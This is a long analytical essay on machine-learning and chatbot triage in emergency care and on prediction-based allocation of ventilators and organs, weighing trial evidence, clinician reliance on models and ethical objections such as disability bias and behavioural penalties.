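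A hospital may not need machine learning to get a similar gain. Medical Economics (2026) describes a simple protocol for using triage information to decide where patients receive care. Stays became 11 minutes shorter in a 13-week field trial with more than 11,000 patients at Mayo Clinic Arizona, and hospitals could adopt the protocol without new software.

### Why a better ranking may not mean better care

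*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, only four of which were similar enough to combine. Those four, which date from 2018 to 2021, tested models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The models had a pooled AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for the ordinary triage scales in the same studies. Each model scored between 0.065 and 0.120 higher than the scale it was compared with.

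That is a substantial lead, though the results varied so much that a model in a new hospital could plausibly score anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. Ashour and colleagues assessed 14 prediction-model studies for risk of bias and rated only one as low-risk. Many researchers had not reported calibration properly or tested their model on patients from other hospitals.

Even a trustworthy AUC is a poor guide to how a model performs at the point where staff act. Suppose ten patients are waiting, two critically ill and eight stable. One model ranks the critically ill patients first and sixth, and another ranks them third and fourth. Both models have an AUC of 0.75, because each ranks the critically ill patient above the stable one in 12 of the 16 possible pairs. If staff can see two patients immediately, they reach one of the critically ill patients by following the first model and neither by following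 the second. If they can see four, they still reach only one with the first model but reach both with the second.

A model with a high AUC can also be predicting the wrong outcome for triage. Intensive-care admission, for instance, doesn't identify patients who need prompt care for other reasons. Sibilio and colleagues give the example of renal colic, the severe pain of a kidney stone, which rarely threatens life. Such a patient could be left in agony for hours even if the model predicts critical illness well. A correct warning also doesn't help if the nurse has already spotted the problem or no bed is free.

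Ashour and colleagues modelled 10,000 emergency visits using studies that reported results at a fixed cut-off. They estimated that AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and produce 45 to 120 more false alarms.

If 500 of 10,000 patients are critically ill, staff who recognise 80% of them miss 100. Recognising 84% would mean 20 fewer missed cases. If the share of other patients correctly judged not to be critical also fell from 90% to 89%, there would be 95 more false alarms.

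Each false alarm puts someone ahead of other patients, and in a full department it can delay a person who is really in danger. Three or four false alarms for each critical illness caught can therefore be a worse trade-off than it sounds. The model also assumes that the extra workload is proportional to the number of false alarms, which is probably wrong when staff are already stretched. The figures are projections, and none of the pooled studies showed that patients did better.

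One randomised trial, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), does report a large benefit. It divided 18,000 adults in a busy Istanbul hospital equally among AI-supported triage and two standard scales, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with Manchester triage. Complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

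These results are hard to believe without replication. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.47. If it comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, an interval that narrow implies about 500 deaths, with roughly 6% of the Manchester group dying before leaving the department. That death rate would be extraordinary for general emergency patients, and changing the order in which doctors see people would have had to prevent more than half of those deaths. Boğa is the paper's only author, and the trial took place in one hospital.

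### Chatbots that rate urgency

Many people now ask a chatbot how urgent their symptoms are before they see a nurse. These chatbots run on large language models, which can work from a patient's own description. Their advice goes to someone with no medical training, who is less able than a nurse to catch a mistake.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, an error known as under-triage. It also rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

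Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases. Two describe an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each condition appears once with test results and once with symptoms alone. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were too low, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma.

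Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or read like a message from a patient, and whether the model had to choose one of four lettered options or could answer in prose.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
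| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's message | Prose | 50% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 21% |

When answering in prose, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The researchers used two other language models to convert each answer into one of the four options, and those models often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the harder answers considered 20 safe, and did not agree that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department.

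So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots put people in danger. But one physician's view of 23 answers doesn't show that the advice was safe, and the models may have given different advice in prose, in which case scoring was not the only problem. A patient too confused to test their own blood needs a clear instruction to seek emergency care.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found much less under-triage in psychiatry. They wrote 112 cases with the help of a language model, and a psychiatrist checked them. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency presentations (5.5%) too low, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In these cases, they often identified severe deterioration but chose the lower level because there was no suicidal intent or violence.

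Of the chatbots' 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. One worried person may accept an unnecessary trip to hospital for the sake of safety. But if a health system gave such advice to millions of people, its waiting rooms would fill with patients who could have been seen later, and nurses would have to triage them all again.

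High accuracy can hide this problem when a test contains many emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half the cases needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to hospital without assessing them would have scored 50%.

Developers have since released newer models, but these have not always been safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot from each of four model families. The share of psychiatric emergencies that the newer chatbot recognised was higher in two families, by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points, unchanged in the third and 3.6 points lower in the fourth.

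Clinicians also disagree about the right answer. When 50 of them rated the psychiatric cases, any two rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Some of the error in these studies therefore reflects disagreement among clinicians. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but some were small, and one had only 126 assessments, too few to rule out rare serious harm.

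### Deferring to the model or ignoring it

The main objection to advisory models is that clinicians may not use the advice well. They may nearly always accept it, so that the model is in effect making the decision while the clinician is held responsible, or nearly always ignore it, so that the hospital has paid for software that doesn't affect care.

Suppose a nurse and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 of them. A nurse who always follows the model will be right 60 times, and one who never does will be right 40 times. A nurse who accepts 80% of the model's advice, whether or not it is correct, will be right 56 times, so the hospital would do better to let the model decide. But a nurse who accepts 80% of the correct advice and only 50% of the wrong advice will be right 68 times. Keeping a human in charge improves accuracy only if that person can tell, at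 least some of the time, when the model is wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients whose breathing was failing, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

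The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. On those figures, advice would do more harm than good once about one prediction in five came from a biased model. The clinicians were answering a survey rather than treating patients, and on a ward they might have been more careful or more rushed.

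ReachMD reported the opposite problem in a Dutch trial, where doctors rarely changed their plans after seeing a machine-learning score. Researchers randomly assigned 1,303 patients in one emergency department to standard care with or without the score, which used blood results, age and sex to predict death within 31 days. Doctors saw the score only after they had fully assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. Admissions, length of stay and intensive-care use were similar in both groups.

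Ignoring a model's advice does no harm if the clinician already knows what the model would add. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, asked more than 500 nurses in seven hospitals to predict at triage whether each patient would be admitted, and compared their predictions with those of a model trained on over a million earlier visits. The study covered nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was no better than using the model alone, epocrates reported.

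That casts some doubt on the claim that nurses and models each contribute something. Supporters of advisory models can answer that admission is an unusually favourable test for the model, because it is a routine decision made by the same hospitals that supplied the training records. They can add that a nurse's observations may matter most in rare cases, which hardly affect an average over 50,000 visits. This answer is reasonable, but it needs evidence from those rare cases.

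Limited evidence suggests that people and models make different mistakes. *AI Falls Short in Emergency Triage* describes a study, presented at the European Emergency Medicine Congress, in which doctors and nurses were more accurate than AI overall, but AI was better than nurses at identifying the most critical cases. The AI also tended to rate patients as more urgent than they were, which makes it easier to catch the critical ones.

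Patients ignore advice too. In one study in the primary-care review, 53% of people whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

### Ways to make clinicians rely on advice less blindly

Designers have tried to help clinicians judge a recommendation by explaining it, as the software in the three US departments does, but the evidence that this works is discouraging. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, some clinicians also saw which parts of a chest X-ray had driven the prediction. With the standard model, these explanations raised the gain in accuracy from 2.9 to 4.4 points. With the biased models, accuracy fell by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference small enough to be chance.

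A model could also report how confident it is, so that clinicians know when to doubt its advice. That works only if its reported confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. The chatbots in the psychiatric study reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies that they rated too low. A hospital would have to test a model's reported confidence against real outcomes before showing it to staff.

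The Dutch trial used a different safeguard by making doctors form a plan before they saw the score. This protects their independent judgment and leaves a record of it, but it may also make them reluctant to change the plan. Doctors in that trial had full assessments and at least four laboratory results for every patient, so the score may have added little. A triage nurse decides with much less information and might find the same kind of advice more useful.

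Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing chatbots in conversations where they can ask questions before giving a final answer. In their experiment, 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. In a conversation, the patient could supply that information, and a nurse using such a tool could correct a false assumption before it affected the recommendation.

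### A trial that could settle the question

Only one of the 27 studies that Ashour and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial, and it tested remote triage. The Istanbul result needs confirmation. A convincing trial of advice would randomise whole emergency departments, because nurses who use the software for one patient may apply what they learn to the next. Each department could switch from ordinary triage to advice on a randomly chosen date, so that researchers could separate the software's effect from seasonal changes. The comparison of the three US departments could not fully do this.

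Nurses would record their choice of triage level throughout the trial, before seeing any advice. Before the switch, the software would run in the background without showing its recommendations. The researchers could identify patients for whom the nurse's choice differed from the model's recommendation, and compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the advice. Averaging over all patients would dilute any effect, since advice that confirms a nurse's choice changes little.

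The main outcomes should be death within about a month and how long critically ill patients wait for treatment. Intensive-care admission would be a poor measure, since doctors might admit more patients simply because the software flagged them. Researchers should also measure how long patients with severe pain wait, so that a gain for one group doesn't hide a loss for another.

Such a trial would need many more patients than the Dutch trial, which had about 650 in each group. In that trial, 6.9% of patients died within 31 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6.2%, researchers would need about 20,000 similar patients in each group. Randomising departments instead of patients would raise the number further, as would including the many emergency patients who are at little risk of dying. A trial this large is still feasible, since the three US departments had more than 80,000 visits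 in 180 days.

Sibilio and colleagues describe a project that will do some of the groundwork in seven Swiss emergency departments. The researchers plan to agree on a way to measure triage accuracy, observe nurses in real time and validate an AI support tool, with final results due in 2029. However, the intervention they plan to evaluate is a staff training programme.

The trial could also include departments where the software sets the initial level and nurses can change it only if the patient gets worse. This would compare advice with the strongest alternative as well as with ordinary triage. If patients did better when nurses had the final say, that would support the claim that clinicians notice what the records omit. If they did equally well under both systems, the argument for advice would be that it keeps a person responsible for the decision.

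## The case against letting a model decide who receives care

Some opponents of letting a model decide would still object if a large trial convinced them that patients do better when the software, rather than a nurse, has the final say. They think a model's decision can wrong a patient even if it saves more lives overall. Others expect the models to fail at what they were designed to do. These arguments have different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

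### Seven recurring flaws

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to organisations basing decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their futures. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples of this practice and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring and loans. They found full or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. Only one of the eight, Optum's ImpactPro, helps decide who gets medical care.

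| Flaw | How it can arise in medicine |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A model that predicts death after a hip replacement doesn't show who would gain most from the operation |
| The predicted outcome differs from the one that matters | ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little |
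| The training records differ from the patients the model will meet | Records of joint operations leave out people who couldn't afford one |
| Some outcomes are hard to predict by any method | Epic, a software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a later study found 0.63 |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | If two groups die at different rates, a calibrated score can't guarantee equal rates of false alarms in both |
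| Patients can't easily contest the result | One model for joint surgery had 3,305 inputs |
| People adapt their behaviour to the score | Hospitals can choose treatments that move a patient up the queue |

Wang and colleagues think developers can't remove these flaws without losing the approach's appeal, which is that it turns existing records into decisions quickly and cheaply. They therefore want officials to treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer has answered all seven objections.

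All seven can occur in medicine, but some of the paper's medical examples are weaker than they look. One is a proposal to use predictions of death to decide which older Americans get a new hip or knee. Replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die within a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, so Wang and colleagues count nearly four wrong decisions for every right one.

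That count is misleading if surgeons can do only a fixed number of operations, because each postponed patient's slot goes to someone else. About 21% of the displaced patients would have died within the year, and their replacements would have had a lower risk of dying. The better criticism is that the risk of death doesn't show who is in the most pain, and that some patients would gladly take the risk if asked.

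Another example is LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a score once proposed for allocating kidneys. The proposal failed partly because the score was not accurate enough, with an AUC of only 0.68. Another reason was that it would have given patients a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their health. Few patients seem likely to let their kidneys fail for a better place in a queue. Doctors' treatment choices in the US heart queue suggest that hospitals are more likely to respond to such incentives.

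Narayanan, Wang and the same two colleagues later conceded, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, that the case for using prediction is stronger in organ matching than in criminal justice. A transplant service has thousands of possible recipients, must decide quickly and can't avoid choosing among people who all have reasonable claims. The researchers also think health outcomes are much more predictable than crime. They find no obvious case for rejecting the UK's liver score outright, although they criticise how it treats younger patients.

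A judge who distrusts a risk score can release the defendant without jailing anyone else, but a transplant service that distrusts its score must still choose which of many patients gets the one liver it has. Requiring developers to justify their model first makes sense only if the service has something better to use in the meantime, and doctors' unaided predictions have several of the same flaws.

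Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which draws at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Officials would not have to claim to know who will do best, but more people could die. First-come, first-served allocation ignores prognosis, as a lottery does, and it led to more deaths than the decision tree in the ventilator simulation. A lottery is most attractive where predictions are poor or candidates' chances are nearly equal.

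### A maximising ethic without a public choice

Even an accurate score needs a goal, and Narayanan and colleagues argue that predictive systems push health services towards utilitarianism, the view that the right choice does the most good overall. Years of life are easy to add up, but it is much harder to calculate what a service owes to someone born with liver disease, or how much weight to give a donor's wish to help their own community. Committees would not want to set a penalty for past drinking, so they leave it out, and the calculation looks neutral. Narayanan and colleagues don't necessarily oppose utilitarianism, but they want the public to decide democratically whether to adopt it.

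This argument is overstated, because a system can use predictions without trying to maximize total years of life. MELD predicts deaths, but it is used to rank patients by urgency, not by how many years a transplant would add. Points systems can also protect patients with rare blood types, even if this somewhat reduces the total years gained. The argument is right that designers can use only what someone has recorded, and that a committee may settle for the goal with the best data.

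Defenders of scores add that every rule embodies values, and that writing a rule down exposes them. First come, first served, for example, implicitly favours people who live near a hospital. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, tries to balance giving hearts to the sickest patients against getting good results from each heart. Under its 2022 policy, candidates need an estimated chance of more than 75% of surviving a year. An earlier version by Zalewska, in *Heart Transplantation*, set the minimum at 50%. Anyone can compare the two documents and ask why the minimum rose, whereas hardly anyone would have known if individual surgeons had become more selective by the same amount.

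A written rule can expose choices about priority that a prediction can't settle, as the UK's rules on heart transplants for children show. Because few children become donors, older children and teenagers often depend on hearts from adults. Until December 2026, hearts from brain-dead donors aged 16 or over went first to adults in the two most urgent tiers (super-urgent and urgent), then to children and small adults in those tiers.

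Doctors at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, asked for a review of how donor hearts are allocated. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) found that among patients listed for an urgent transplant between April 2018 and March 2023, 19% of the children had died within a year, compared with 12% of the adults. The working group included specialists, two transplant recipients and the mother of a third. Its members thought the public might want children to come before adults where the law allowed it, though they cited no survey. They also discussed ranking urgent children ahead of super-urgent adults, but considered it unfair.

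On 2 December 2026 the service announced that from the following week it would offer suitable adult hearts to urgently ill children before adults. It expected a third more children to receive a heart, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

Statisticians can estimate how many children and adults will die under the old order and the new one, but people who accept the same estimates can still disagree about which order to use. Suppose statisticians predicted that six fewer children and seven more adults would die each year under the new order. A service that wanted the fewest deaths would keep the old order, while one that wanted the most years of life would probably change it. Someone who thinks children have a special claim because they have lived so little would change it even if the years lost and gained were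 equal.

The change also supports a proposal by Wang and colleagues to use broad categories rather than individual risk scores for some decisions. They give the example of the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials put health workers near the front of the line, partly because of their risk and partly to recognize the danger they had accepted for others. People could understand the categories, argue about them and estimate when their own turn would come.

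A category is less precise than a score, and publishing it doesn't mean the public chose it. The working group first met in April 2025, more than 19 months before the announcement, and the change followed pressure from doctors, families and members of Parliament. Patients without such advocates may wait longer for a rule to change. Older principles, such as treating the sickest first, need the same scrutiny. St. Laurent (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of American Heart Association guidance, calls for continued evaluation of whether that principle remains fair and effective for allocating hearts.

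### Patients as members of a statistical class

Some critics think a hospital shouldn't decide whether a person gets a ventilator based on what happened to similar patients in the past. They believe the hospital owes each patient a judgment about their own case, and reasons the patient can understand and dispute.

The usual reply is that clinicians also judge patients as members of classes. A surgeon who thinks a frail man won't survive an operation is relying on what happened to other frail patients, learned from experience or a textbook. Every prognosis requires generalising in this way.

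This reply is correct, but it leaves open which group of patients to compare someone with. Suppose 200 patients have identical blood results and 60 of them die. A model that uses only blood results gives each of them a 30% risk. But 100 of the patients are frail, and 45 of those die, compared with 15 of the other 100. A model that includes frailty therefore gives risks of 45% and 15%. Both models are perfectly calibrated, yet they could put the same patient on different sides of a cut-off. The 30% depends on what information the model uses, so it is not a fact about the patient in the way that a blood group is.

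Using a narrower class of patients often helps, but only until the class becomes too small for reliable estimates, as may have happened when researchers added age to the ventilator tree. Some facts will be too rare to appear in any model. For example, if a drug that doctors stopped this morning has doubled a patient's creatinine, the patient's MELD score will rise. A doctor who knows about the drug can see that the score exaggerates the danger.

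The demand for individual assessment is a much stronger argument for letting someone correct or override a score than for having no score. But doctors who can make exceptions for good reasons could also use them to help favoured patients, and review boards may rarely refuse, as in the US heart transplant queue.

A formula can provide more exact reasons for a decision than a doctor's impression can, if the health service shares them. Narayanan and colleagues describe a 31-year-old woman who asked the National Health Service to explain its liver score and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She found that doctors couldn't override the score and patients couldn't appeal. A simpler formula alone would not have guaranteed her an explanation, since the service could have withheld that too. Patients also need to know why the service chose to predict one outcome rather than another,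 which they can't learn from a list of inputs and weights.

### Disabled patients and the length or quality of life

Some health bodies count quality-adjusted life years, which give a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. Narayanan and colleagues note that this adjustment lowers the priority of disabled people. Suppose two patients will die soon without a transplant. One has a disability and would live 20 years with the organ. The other has no disability and would live 15. If the health body gives each year with the disability a weight of 0.6, the first patient's 20 years count as 12, so the organ goes to the second patient, who would live five years less.

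The objection to weighting patients' expected years of life by quality is that it treats a disabled person's survival as worth less. The quality score may also be wrong, since doctors tend to underrate patients' quality of life. A service can avoid both problems by counting only the years, which puts a patient expected to live 20 more years ahead of one expected to live fewer.

Ranking patients by expected years of survival disadvantages people whose disability shortens their lives. Supporters can say that such a ranking treats everyone with the same prognosis equally, whatever the cause. Opponents answer that the burden still falls on a group that already has worse access to much else, and that some of the lost years result from poor care or poverty rather than the disability itself.

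Pittsburgh's planners avoided this by leaving out long-term survival, but as a result their policy will sometimes give up decades of life. Whether to accept that loss is a moral question, though disability law limits the answers a hospital may adopt.

Considering only short-term survival can still put disabled patients at a disadvantage. SOFA assesses the nervous system with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how patients speak, move and open their eyes. Someone who could not speak before falling ill may receive extra points for a disability that has no effect on their chance of surviving pneumonia. Staff can correct this by scoring the patient against their usual condition, if the policy lets them.

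### Penalties for what patients have not yet done

Some predictions are about what a patient will do. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical people who are each twice as likely as average to reject a new liver within a year, one because their immune system is primed to attack it and the other because they are unlikely to take the drugs that prevent rejection. If the expected result is the same, should the service rank them differently?

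Many people feel that it matters whether a patient would lose priority for a liver because of a choice. Courts don't punish people for crimes that a model predicts they will commit. Refusing someone a liver because they might start drinking again looks like punishing them for a predicted choice, and they may die before they face it.

Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues agree that it is difficult to justify holding patients morally responsible in advance, and they base their case for using behavioural predictions on outcomes instead. A return to drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant, and if the new liver fails, another patient has lost the chance to use it. On this view, giving lower priority to a patient who is predicted to drink again is no more a punishment than giving it to the patient with the overactive immune system.

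They also cite precedents. Doctors refuse opioids to patients who seem likely to misuse them, and psychiatrists can detain people they expect to cause harm. The parallels are imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because such decisions are often partly for the patient's own good and refusing a prescription is rarely fatal. Transplantation is a closer precedent, because clinicians already predict behaviour when they decide who may join the list. Under UK guidelines, teams should select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to damaging drinking.

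A score can depend on behaviour without anyone intending it. The UK's liver score uses hepatitis C status, which reflects the biology of the infection but is also associated with drinking and injecting drugs. Removing every such input would make the survival predictions worse, but keeping them means the service already uses behaviour to some extent.

Accuracy is a more practical worry. One early model for predicting harmful drinking after a liver transplant had an AUC of 0.692 on outside data, and about 18 of every 100 patients it flagged did not return to harmful drinking. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues compare this with MELD, whose AUC they put at about 0.7, and conclude that anyone who accepts MELD can't easily reject behavioural predictions as too inaccurate. But low accuracy counted against the kidney score LYFT, which had nearly the same AUC, so there is no agreed standard for how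 accurate a model must be.

The comparison with MELD is also inexact, because MELD predicts death, whereas the drinking model predicts drinking, which raises the risk of death. Suppose 60% of patients who drink again survive five years, compared with 85% of those who don't. If 82% of flagged patients drink again, their average chance of survival is 0.82 × 60 + 0.18 × 85, or 64.5%. If 30% of the other patients drink again, their average is 77.5%. The difference between the two groups is 13 percentage points, about half the 25-point difference between patients who drink again and those who don't. A service that treated every flagged patient as certain to drink again would penalise them nearly twice as much as these figures justify.

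Behaviour may also change with help. A clinic that expects a patient to miss doses can arrange reminders or support at home, and one that expects a relapse can offer alcohol treatment, after which the prediction may no longer apply. Immune risks can respond to treatment too, so the two kinds of risk differ only in degree. Clinics still have good reason to offer help before lowering anyone's priority and to let patients present new evidence, such as a year without alcohol.

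### Blame when a rule decides

Suppose a patient dies after a hospital used a model's score to give the last ventilator to someone else, and the family asks who is responsible. The nurse entered the measurements correctly and had no power to change the result. The programmers never knew the patient, and the committee approved the cut-off years earlier. If blame requires both control over a decision and knowledge of what was at stake, each of them seems to have an excuse. Critics conclude that patients are owed a person who must answer for the choice, and that delegation removes that person.

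One reply to the claim that no one is responsible is that several people share the responsibility. The committee knew that its cut-off would exclude some patients who could have survived, and the hospital chose to adopt it. They can answer for the rule even if they never met the person it excluded. Hospitals can also name in advance who will investigate errors and who can suspend the score. Courts may divide liability differently from how ethicists divide blame.

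Putting a clinician in charge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A doctor who has seconds to approve a recommendation and no means of checking it can be blamed for the decision but has no real control over it. The objection is therefore strongest against systems without an override, an appeal or a named person responsible for them. An organisation can provide all three, but each takes staff time and so reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Wang and colleagues make this argument about appeals.

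### What patients and the public accept

Surveys suggest that patients want a person to be responsible. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 162 people attending hospital for scans answered a questionnaire. Most thought AI in healthcare would be useful (78%) and that hospitals should use it (64%), but 71% said doctors should be responsible for decisions that involve it, and there was strong opposition to AI deciding by itself. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, describes transplant recipients in the UK as generally open to AI but wary of its unsupervised use for high-stakes tasks.

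People answer differently when asked about a particular use. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* surveyed 172 members of the UK public online, and 69.2% found using AI in liver allocation acceptable. Respondents valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency more than empathy or an explanation they could follow, but they worried that AI would dehumanise care and miss important nuances. Even a modest fall in donations could cancel the benefit of a better ranking, though 72.7% said AI allocation would not make them less likely to donate their own organs.

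*Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* surveyed patients in Aachen, Germany, aged 18 to 87 and with a wide range of conditions. They generally supported AI in diagnosis and treatment, but more than three-quarters rejected it for triage. The researchers suggest that fear and uncertainty about triage add to uncertainty about AI.

The British and German results may not conflict, because the two groups answered different questions in different countries, and one group were patients while the other came from an online panel. People in a waiting room may also expect to speak to a nurse, whereas few people see how a transplant service ranks its list. Neither result shows what people would accept if they knew how decisions are made now.

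*Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation* found that only 11.6% of patients had heard of AI in transplantation, and that on average they rated their knowledge of it at 0.5 out of 10. Their view of AI was still moderately positive, at 5.8 out of 10. Because patients know so little about it, their opinions could change quickly after a scandal or a success.

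Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues asked the same 172 people in the UK which factors should give a patient priority for a liver. A higher likelihood of taking medication was chosen by 78.6%, and lower future alcohol use by 76.5%. Only 24.7% chose a lower likelihood of committing crimes, and 21.2% chose a greater future contribution to society. Most people therefore accepted giving priority for behaviour that affects the transplant, but rejected giving it for social worth, which Seattle's dialysis committee once considered.

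The researchers then randomly divided the participants into two groups and described a patient who was twice as likely as another to lose a new liver. In the group told that the cause was the immune system, 91.9% agreed that the other patient should come first, compared with 69.8% in the group told that the cause was a failure to take medication. Both groups were told that the AI's prediction came from a genetic test and was right 90% of the time. No genetic test can predict that accurately whether someone will take their pills, so the 69.8% may overstate support for any model a hospital could use. But some participants may have doubted the 90% figure and given the prediction less weight.

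Surveys can show whether a policy will keep the public's trust, but not whether it is fair. A majority might approve of a rule that harms a small group of disabled patients, most of whom would not be in the sample. And a few people see AI as the fairer option. In *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, which asked members of the public how to ration critical care in an extreme pandemic, one participant proposed letting a machine decide because any person choosing would leave "room for biases".

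### The questions on which the positions part

Some of these disagreements are factual. The case for ranking depends on whether records of past patients can show how long each candidate would live with and without the treatment, and whether the gains in simulations hold up in real hospitals. The case for advisory models depends on clinicians recognising at least some of the model's mistakes. Opponents who rely on the seven flaws must show that those flaws are worse than the errors doctors make unaided. All sides need to know whether the errors fall mainly on patients who are already badly served.

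Other disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known. People would still have to decide whether to favour the patient who will die soonest or the one who will gain most, and whether youth, disability or expected behaviour should count. They would also have to decide what to do if a fixed rule saved more lives than clinicians who could depart from it. Those who want a model to rank patients would follow the rule, while those who want it only to advise clinicians might accept a few more deaths to keep a responsible person in charge, and would have to say how many. Someone who believes that every patient is owed a decision by a responsible person might refuse to give a number.

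## Whether records of past patients can show who would benefit

Benefit, the survival that a treatment adds, is a difference between two averages. If T is survival time and x is everything on record about a patient, then:

Benefit = E[T | treated, x] − E[T | untreated, x]

E means the average over all patients with the same data x. "Treated" has to mean "if staff treated all of these patients", and "untreated" has to mean "if staff treated none of them". Each patient's record contains only one of the two survival times. We can observe how long someone lived after receiving a liver, but not how long the same person would have lived without it. Statisticians call the unobserved survival time a counterfactual outcome.

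Comparing past patients who had a treatment with similar patients who didn't shows who would benefit only if two conditions hold. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, doctors' choices of treatment must be unrelated to prognosis, and the records must include both treated and untreated patients. Good doctors routinely violate both conditions, because they choose treatments according to how they expect each patient to do, and they rely on signs that nobody writes down. A larger database reduces chance error but not this bias.

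### Treatment hidden in the outcome

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997). They built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on 4,352 others. They wanted to help doctors decide whom to treat in hospital and whom to send home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced simple if-then rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. A doctor who used the rule to decide on admission would have sent home some of the patients who most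 needed hospital care.

The models learned to predict death under the care that hospitals gave at the time, but the decision required the risk of death at home. Testing the models on the other 4,352 patients could not expose this problem. If hospitals had treated those patients the same way, the asthma rule would have made the predictions for them more accurate.

The project's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The researchers still rejected the networks for use on patients. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they couldn't inspect a network for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have done well because doctors treated them aggressively. With logistic regression, the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

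Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so that a doctor can inspect and redraw any curve. Its AUC on the pneumonia data was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also assigned a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

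Redrawing a curve is useful, but the new curve comes from the doctor's opinion. The records contain asthma patients who went to intensive care, so they can't show the risk for one who goes home. People also tend to correct only what surprises them. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knew. If a model had underrated the chances of patients whom doctors already thought hopeless, doctors would have taken the error as confirmation of their view.

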